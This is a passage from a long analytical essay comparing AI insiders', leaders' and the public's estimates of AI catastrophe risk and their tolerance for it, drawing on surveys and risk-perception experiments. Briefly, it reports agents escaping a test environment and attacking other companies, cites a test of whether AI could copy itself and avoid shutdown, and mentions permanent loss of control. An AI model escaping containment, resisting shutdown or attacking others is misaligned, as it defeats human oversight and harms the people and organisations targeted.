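Men were more positive about AI than women in both groups, so a shortage of women among the experts could explain a small part of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three in four experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

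The public and the experts differ most over whether AI will benefit them personally, but some of this gap is probably not a disagreement, since a researcher who expects to gain and a cashier who expects to lose can both be right. About three-quarters of each group thought AI would leave fewer jobs for cashiers. Among the experts, 76% expected to benefit personally but only 56% expected AI to be good for the United States, so at least one in five expected a personal gain without expecting a national one. Expecting to gain could make someone keener to press ahead, although Pew's figures don't show that it did.

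On some questions, experts were as worried as the public or more so. They were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and slightly more likely to be highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. They also shared the public's doubts about government and companies. More than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among experts, 39% of those at private companies and 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

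A person can be excited about AI and still distrust the companies that build it. Excitement is also a poor guide to how much risk a person thinks AI poses. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could truthfully report being more excited than concerned if they expected enough benefit in the other 90% of cases.

Experts and the public disagree about how often Americans interact with AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans did so at least several times a day, while only 27% of adults said the same. Yam added that people don't always know when they are interacting with AI, so the experts could be closer to the truth. She also contrasted AI with the internet and smartphones, which people knowingly chose to use. People often accept less risk when they have not chosen it, and the experts in Pew's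 survey had at least chosen to work with AI.

### Agreement on harms, disagreement on benefits

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared 4,260 researchers from around the world with members of the British public. When researchers chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, their top three were the same as the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The team had expected the two groups to hold markedly different opinions.

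The groups were much further apart on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public.

Choosing the same harms from a list does not show that insiders and the public agree about the size of the risk. Two people can both put cybercrime in their top three while one thinks it ten times as likely to ruin somebody's life as the other does. The answers may still mean that insiders see the same danger and expect more in return. In the break-even formula, they would then agree with the public about p and L but have a larger G, and would therefore accept more risk.

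Better support comes from an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe. Bao's team sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, roughly twice the 21% who saw mainly benefit. Among the public, 21% saw a lot of both and 4% saw mainly benefit.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 3% gave an answer about existential risk and about another 4% mentioned aligning or controlling AI systems. They see these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy.

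The result shows that most researchers weren't preoccupied with extinction in the summer of 2024, but not how likely they thought it was, because each person could name only one worry. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance but was certain that criminals would misuse AI might well have named misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they thought such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. That is a fair complaint about forecasting surveys, but without probabilities, readers can't distinguish researchers who see little danger from those who see a great deal and accept it.

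In a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI researchers, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This result is less informative than it looks because each researcher could decide what counted as acceptable.

Practitioners and the public differ more clearly over a rule that would restrict practitioners. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public, and asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Most people in both groups were against it, but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public.

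Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, because faster research can bring them promotion and higher pay, while many of the public's jobs are under threat. They also note that a strict rule would help companies in countries with laxer copyright laws. A practitioner could therefore favour the laxer rule out of self-interest or fear of foreign competition. These two motives are also hard to separate in the AI race. The sample is weak because participants came from university email lists, social media and a site where people exchange survey answers, but the gap between 31% and 4% is too wide to be due to chance.

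### What staff and forecasters expect

Anthropic staff expect far more from AI than American adults do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed both groups for *The AI expectations gap*, research they carried out at Anthropic. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

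Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, adds that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. The researchers think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the job market. Of the adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff, and both groups may be describing their own work accurately.

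This is a disagreement about facts, and it could lead people with identical values to accept very different risks. The researchers put people's answers into a model of the economy. The median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. If growth would be 2% without AI, the adult expects a gain of 3.4 points from AI and the staff member expects 15.1, about 4.4 times as much. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be equally bad, with a loss 20 times the gain the adult expects. That loss is only about 4.5 times the gain the staff member expects, so the break-even risk is 4.8% for the adult and 18% for the staff member.

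One year's growth is a crude measure of what AI might bring. Expecting faster progress could make the staff member more willing to take risks, but also more afraid, since an AI able to make great discoveries would be harder to control. The survey's main findings cover only work, discovery and the economy.

Forecasters with no obvious stake in AI companies are also more hopeful than the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

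Superforecasters were more hopeful than the experts, which suggests that experts aren't hopeful only because AI pays their salaries. But the public on this panel was also much more hopeful than the public in Pew's survey, where only 17% expected a good effect over the same period. This may be because the surveys were two years apart, or because people willing to make forecasts in repeated surveys may be unusually interested in AI. The size of the gap between experts and the public depends a good deal on which members of the public take part.

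The public also expects slower progress than experts do. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So the public's wish for a slowdown doesn't come from overestimating how fast AI will improve. If people came to share the experts' forecasts, they might want a slowdown more strongly, or they might decide the benefits were worth the danger.

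Surveys of outside experts are a poor guide to what the heads of AI companies think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the same panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced such a proof in September 2026. On this question the company leaders had a better sense of how fast AI was moving, which is some reason to take their estimates of the danger seriously too. But they could still be wrong about the danger, and they have a larger financial stake in the answer than the panel does.

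### Whom the surveys miss

None of these samples represents the people who set the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center had too few responses from experts in government to report their views separately. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The forecasting panel includes industry leaders, but its published results combine their answers with those of scientists, economists and policy researchers. Anthropic surveyed a single company, whose staff had chosen to work for an employer that often talks about how powerful AI will become.

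People also choose whether to answer, which can bias the results. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 published researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They received 4,260 usable responses, about 4.3% of those invited. Researchers who fear extinction may have been especially keen to respond, or may have ignored an email about AI in everyday life, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

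Without a proper survey of executives, the best evidence about their beliefs is what a few of them have said.

### Probabilities from insiders

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject to a huge audience.

| Person | Position | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
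| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | 9 September 2026 | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | By September 2026 | As high as 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel-winning AI researcher | By September 2026 | 10–20% that AI causes human extinction |

Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone by a deadline, while Amodei's phrase could include outcomes that most people survive, so Hubinger isn't necessarily the more optimistic of the two. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, they will permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die".

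These insiders don't regard the danger as negligible, and Americans in general may not be more frightened than they are. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" could mean 15% to one person and 60% to another, so the public's typical estimate may be well above Hubinger's or close to it.

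Some readers suspect that AI company staff exaggerate the risk. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon claims the opposite, writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Coxon was leaving the industry and had little reason to advertise it, though somebody who resigns in protest may remember colleagues' fears better than their reassurances. Hubinger also admitted in the post that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which few marketing departments would want to publicize.

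Uncertainty about a risk estimate is not a reason to discount it, because being unsure of a probability doesn't make it smaller. Inside an AI company, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Under the break-even formula, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should make the same choice as someone who is sure it is 10%. The unsure person also has more reason to wait, because research might reveal which figure is right.

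These four people are not a representative sample. People who publish a probability of extinction have usually thought about it a lot, and journalists repeat high estimates more often than low ones. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and a survey of everyone with power over the pace of AI development would presumably find many who agree with him.

### What a high estimate reveals about risk tolerance

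Amodei and Hubinger give high estimates of the danger and still work on building AI, so different beliefs about the danger can't fully explain the gap. If Amodei's 25% referred to catastrophe and holding back would remove the danger, he should go ahead only if he counted the loss as less than 3 times the gain. For Hubinger, at 10%, the limit would be 9 times. Both ratios are low when the loss is the death of everyone. As Axios pointed out, almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a passenger who refuses to board a plane loses only a trip.

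So a belief that AI is safe can't be the whole explanation, at least at Anthropic. This doesn't mean that Amodei and Hubinger tolerate high risks, because neither could remove the danger by stopping. According to Coxon, as reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Their choice depends on how much they personally add to the risk or reduce it.

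For a safety researcher, the difference in risk may well favour staying. A researcher who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if they stay and 10.1% if they leave should stay, even if they would accept no risk for any benefit, because leaving increases the risk. Staying is harder to justify for an engineer who makes models more capable. If their work raises the risk from 10% to 10.1%, they need some reason to think the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk are worth taking.

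Coxon and Hubinger may therefore disagree less than their choices suggest. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, while Hubinger works on making models safe. Even with the same estimate and the same tolerance for risk, Coxon could sensibly leave and Hubinger stay. Stanciuc instead presents them as judging the same reasoning differently, with Coxon finding it too weak to keep working under and Hubinger finding it good enough.

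Amodei's position is more ambiguous because he runs a company that does both kinds of work. His call for a slowdown doesn't show that he is unwilling to take a high risk, since a leader willing to take one could still prefer a lower risk.

Much therefore depends on what people at each company believe about their rivals, and companies may have different reasons for racing. According to Maxwell, Coxon said that Anthropic understands what superintelligence could do but races anyway because it fears others would be less responsible, while many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes. If Coxon is right, better evidence about the danger might change minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic would need better evidence about its rivals. This is one former employee's impression, and OpenAI's leaders have also publicly described the danger.

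A pollster could ask company heads and ministers how likely they think catastrophe is, and how high that probability would have to be for them to stop if every rival were certain to stop too. The second answer would be close to a person's real tolerance for risk, because the question removes competition as a reason to continue. It would still be only a stated preference, and a company head would know that regulators and shareholders might read it.

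## Experiments on risk-taking and on whether shared facts end disagreement

The heads of AI companies have not said in any survey how much risk would make them stop development, so the closest evidence comes from studies of other leaders. Researchers have tested how politicians and chief executives in general handle risk, and how much risk ordinary people will accept. They have also brought together people who disagree about AI to see whether argument and evidence change their minds.

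### Do leaders take more risks than other people?

Chief executives appear unusually willing to take risks with money. The economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to more than 1,000 of them for *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013). In one question, the executives chose between two jobs. The first paid their present income for life, while the second had an even chance of doubling that income and an even chance of cutting it by a fraction such as a third. The executives were significantly more tolerant of risk than the general population, and more optimistic.

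Graham, Harvey and Puri measured leaders' optimism, which lowers their estimate of a risk, and their risk tolerance, which raises the risk they will accept. These traits are close to beliefs and values, though neither measure concerned AI.

Executives' wealth weakens the comparison. Someone who earns $5 million a year can lose a third of it and still live very well, so they might take the second job without being any bolder than a teacher who refuses it. Executives were also compared with the population at large, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap would remain among people of the same age, sex, education and wealth.

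Studies of German politicians come closer to answering that. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) reported a late-2011 survey of the Bundestag. A later study by Heß and colleagues, *Are political representatives more risk-loving than the electorate?*, also covered four state parliaments. Politicians were significantly more willing to take risks than the average citizen in several areas of life, and the difference remained after the researchers matched politicians with similar citizens.

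So this gap isn't only due to politicians being older, more often male or better educated. Politics may attract people who are comfortable with risk, since a politician's job depends on the next election. But the surveys relied on how people described themselves, and someone willing to risk their own career might be unwilling to risk other people's lives.

### How leaders respond to the wording of a choice

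Politicians' tolerance for risk is also not fixed. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to several common decision-making anomalies, and the framing of a choice strongly affected how they treated risk.

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's standard example of framing, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses.

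The argument about China presents a slowdown as a certain loss, so it may make a dangerous race look more attractive than another description of the same facts would. In the experiments, politicians were also more inclined than other people to put more into a project because they had already spent heavily on it, and to keep whatever policy the researchers presented as the existing one. Governments and companies have already spent enormous sums on AI, and pressing ahead is the existing policy. If politicians behave the same way on AI, they will be slow to change course even when they have good reason to.

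These are mostly failures to weigh options consistently, which is different from caring less about catastrophe. A leader who noticed them might want to correct them.

### Paired experiments on leaders and the public

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, reached a more reassuring conclusion about leaders in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. They changed something about a question and measured how much the answers shifted. The size of the shift differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12%, after a correction for the false positives expected from so many tests.

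Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked Kertzer's result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 comparisons that weren't real political treatments and merged similar ones, which left 90. The share with a significant difference rose to 23%, so the finding mostly held up.

They also found that hardly any of the treatments worked. Only 28 had a clear effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects nobody, the two groups will look alike even if they would react differently to a stronger one. Among the 28 that did move the public, the two groups differed in 43% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because selecting treatments that moved the public a lot includes some where the movement was partly chance. The true figure for effective treatments may well lie between 12% and 43%.

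A more basic limitation for this question is that the experiments measured how much people's views changed, not where they started. Suppose a warning cuts support for a risky policy from 70% to 60% among leaders and from 40% to 30% among the public. Kertzer's method would show no difference between the groups, because support fell by ten points in both, but most leaders would still support the policy and most of the public would still oppose it.

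Kertzer also compared the foreign policy views of American leaders and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. Depending on the year, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 before adjusting for demographic differences, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from those demographic differences rather than from holding a leadership role.

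However, the gap can be large even when the correlation is high. If 70%, 50% and 30% of leaders support three risky policies, and 50%, 30% and 10% of the public do, the correlation is perfect, but support among leaders is 20 points higher for each policy.

The evidence on matched groups is mixed. Demographics seem to account for much of the disagreement over foreign policy, but not for all of the difference between German politicians and the public in how willing they say they are to take risks. Matching tests whether decision-makers differ from demographically similar members of the public, but voters care about whether they differ from the public as a whole. If company heads accepted more risk only because most of them are rich men, they would still be making a different decision from the one the public would make.

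Local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power in five experiments run by Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in closely fought districts and people who found their opponents especially threatening. The experiments tested values more than beliefs, and they suggest that many citizens would also be tempted to race to develop AI if they held a leader's job and faced a rival they feared.

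### Two ways to measure acceptable risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use people's existing behavior to estimate how much risk they accept. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumed that society finds a tolerable balance between risk and benefit through trial and error. Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit as the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from things they couldn't easily avoid, such as the electricity supply.

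Starr also estimated that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Under the break-even formula, when the loss is far larger than the gain, doubling the gain only about doubles the risk worth accepting. Either people don't follow the formula when they weigh risks, or money is a poor measure of the benefit they get from activities such as skiing.

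In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also judged how much risk would be acceptable for each, so the study measured both beliefs and values.

Participants generally thought existing risks were too high, and how dangerous they thought an activity was had little relationship to how much good they thought it did. Fischhoff and colleagues found a relationship only in the levels of risk that participants called acceptable, which were higher for more beneficial activities. Starr may therefore have been right that people trade risk against benefit, but wrong to assume that existing risk levels already reflect the trade they want.

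The same dispute arises over AI. An observer using Starr's method could take heavy use of chatbots as acceptance of whatever dangers later AI systems bring, while one using Fischhoff's would have to ask people whether they accept those dangers. Starr's inference is especially weak for AI catastrophe because it depends on people having had time to learn how dangerous something is and to turn it down.

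Fischhoff's results are also a reason to read surveys of AI with some caution. If people think most technologies should be safer than they are, a large majority saying so about AI doesn't prove that they find AI unusually frightening. Fischhoff's participants were 76 members of one civic group, who can't represent the whole public, though later research has used the method with many other groups.

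### Why people want imposed risks to be smaller

Part of the explanation is that people usually gain more from risks they choose. A skier expects to enjoy the slope, while somebody who lives next to a chemical works may gain nothing from it. Death is equally bad for both, but the neighbour gains much less, so the neighbour's break-even risk is lower. People also have some control over the risks they choose. A skier can slow down or go home when the weather turns, and so may be safer than the average figures imply.

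A third reason applies even if people judge all kinds of risk alike. Suppose 10 people in 100 would accept a 1% risk of death for some thrill. If the activity is voluntary, only those 10 take part and nobody objects. If someone imposes the same risk on all 100, 90 object, although nobody's values have changed. People who found or fund AI companies resemble the 10, but they can't take this risk without imposing it on everyone else.

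Many people would also say that exposing others to danger without their consent is wrong in itself, even if the danger is small and the benefit is fair. Fischhoff and colleagues asked participants to rate each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people chose it, whether they could control it, how new it was and how much they dreaded it. These ratings helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit, and an AI catastrophe would rate poorly on nearly all nine characteristics.

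What would satisfy the public depends on their main reason for objecting. If people object because they expect little benefit, a company could win some of them over by sharing its profits or making its medicines cheap. If they object because nobody asked them, more money wouldn't help, and they would want a vote or a veto.

### How much AI risk people say they will accept

An Australian survey of 933 people comes closer to measuring risk tolerance than the polls on pace do. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel compares this with forecasters' estimates of catastrophic AI risk and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous.

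That multiple is hard to interpret. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000. That figure is a small chance of an enormous disaster averaged over many years, not a forecast of 600,000 deaths every year. Some respondents were probably also thinking about driverless cars or medical software when they asked for AI to be as safe as an airliner. Hardly anyone would ask for AI to be less safe than a plane, so the 94% is weak evidence of what people would give up to get that safety.

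Noetel's other questions presented explicit trade-offs. Of the respondents, 80% favoured delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

The ten-year result does not require people to be very cautious. The delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so by the formula it is worthwhile if its harm is less than 4.5% of the sum of the gain and the loss. If waiting ten years destroys a tenth of the gain, anyone who counts the loss as more than about 1.2 times the gain should agree to wait. Most of the bolder leaders imagined earlier would also agree to wait.

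A 50-year delay is harder to justify. If it destroyed half the gain and reduced the risk by the same amount, only people who counted the loss as more than about 10 times the gain should support it. Refusing a 1% risk requires counting the loss as at least 99 times the gain, whereas a leader willing to go ahead at 10% must count it as less than 9 times the gain. If the Australian answers can be taken at face value, half the public weighs the loss against the gain more than ten times as heavily as that leader does.

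People may have refused for other reasons, though. If they counted only their own years of life, most should have accepted the bargain, since a 1% chance of losing 40 years is an average loss of 0.4 years and the reward is 20. Some presumably refused because they were thinking of everyone else, including people not yet born. Others may have doubted that AI would solve climate change, even though they were asked to assume it, so their answers would reflect a belief as well as a value. Some people also reject any exchange of lives for benefits and would have refused even at 0.01%. Only a survey that varied the percentage for each person could distinguish them from people whose limit is just below 1%.

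Noetel used the results to argue for compulsory safety testing. Someone with a different aim might have asked about other benefits, such as a cure for a respondent's own illness, which could persuade more people than a solution to climate change. Still, the questions gave people definite numbers, and the answers heavily favoured caution.

Companies that work with other dangerous technologies seldom decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level after weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and reducing it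 would normally be compulsory. A limit of 10% would still allow far more risk than the 1% that half of Noetel's respondents rejected.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If people disagreed about AI mainly because they lacked information, studying the subject together for long enough should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this over eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

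Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other 11 were AI experts concerned about the risk. They read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

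| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| One of several extremely bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

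The concerned group's estimates of AI risk began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The discussion did not cause all of that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each group of participants could summarise the other's arguments well, so it is hard to blame the result on laziness or confusion. The groups mostly agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, appeared. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

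These starting points work like different priors, which Aumann's theorem rules out by assumption. A person who thinks large changes are nearly always slow needs much more evidence to expect a sudden one.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer due by 2030 that would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

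That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few years of evidence will end the argument. But the figure is an average over possible answers, weighted by how likely participants thought each one was, so a result that both sides think improbable can add little to the average even if it would have a large effect. Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked other companies, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

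The project measured only beliefs, but some sceptics volunteered remarks about values that did not follow the split between the two groups. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. If decision-makers felt the same, they could agree on a slowdown without first agreeing on the facts.

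Whether this disagreement affects what someone should do depends on how much risk they would accept. Someone who would accept at most a 0.1% risk should hold back whichever group is right, because even the sceptics' final estimate is 0.12%. Someone who would accept 1% should go ahead if the sceptics are right and hold back if the concerned group is. The factual question decides the matter for anyone whose limit is between 0.12% and 20%, and eight weeks of work did little to settle it.

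Only twenty-two people took part, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled opinions would probably have changed their views more. Scholars in similar collaborations on other subjects don't often switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

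### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 changed people's estimates much faster. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

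Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change, because the average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
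|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the self-described experts became more worried. Before the event, people's knowledge of the arguments had no significant relationship to their estimates. After an hour of shared information, people who had known less gave higher estimates, so the event created a difference between newcomers and experts. However, only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and in a group that small this could easily be chance.

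The results from this audience may not generalise. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are already interested in the danger, and their median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. Some listeners may have felt they should look persuaded, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a month.

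The survey measured beliefs and one judgement about priorities. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. But 43% had initially put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% must have held an estimate that low and still called reducing the risk a global priority. People evidently don't need to share a risk estimate to agree that a danger deserves attention, though calling something a priority is a much smaller commitment than accepting a delay.

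### When evidence changes minds

The two results are fairly consistent. The Harvard newcomers had few settled views, so each new argument could change their minds. The 22 forecasters and experts had already heard most of the arguments and had reasons for discounting the ones they rejected. If this is right, information could change the public's view of AI quite quickly but have little effect on people who have worked on it for years.

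Knowledge doesn't consistently make people calmer or more alarmed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the field may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about it. At Harvard, by contrast, familiarity and concern were unrelated before the talk.

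Evidence can change even stubborn factual beliefs under the right conditions. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on experiments in which believers in a conspiracy theory talked to an AI chatbot that answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, and the method still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. This gives some support to Shulman's hope that AI advisers could help opponents agree. But past events leave records that a chatbot can cite, and there are no comparable records of how superintelligence turns out, so the advisers would have less evidence to work with where opinions differ most.

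Knowing which kind of belief is in dispute also helps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, notes that people divided over AI risk share an interest in making AI beneficial and avoiding catastrophe. It sorts each side's premises in debates from the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Listing premises this way could reveal the factual claims that, as Shulman pointed out, are often part of disputes about values.

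Deliberative polls are designed to show what the public would think after learning more. A random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one in 2023 with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It measured beliefs about AI and attitudes to how AI chatbots should behave, but it was not about the pace of AI development. A deliberative poll on pace could record people's risk estimates and risk tolerance before and after the discussion, and show whether either converged.

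Decision-makers would still have to pay attention to the result, and expertise can make them less likely to do so. In *The Expertise Curse*, Pereira and Öhberg (2021) ran two experiments with Swedish politicians. Those who knew more about a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, whichever side the politicians were on. Pereira and Öhberg argue that this happens because knowledge makes politicians more confident in their own positions. That confidence may be reasonable in a dispute over how a technology works, but it is harder to defend when voters understand the danger well enough and want less of it, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an authority on how much risk other people should bear.

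Leaders can also be wrong about what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If officials make the same mistake about AI, they may assume voters would reject an agreement with China that many voters would support.

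## Models of how much risk a person would accept for growth or a longer life

Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives. Theorists have calculated how much risk people should accept if they care mainly about their own consumption and lifespan, and many of their answers are far higher than 1%. The calculations also show how people who agree about the danger could still want AI to develop at different paces because they differ in age, wealth or confidence.

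### What faster growth is worth

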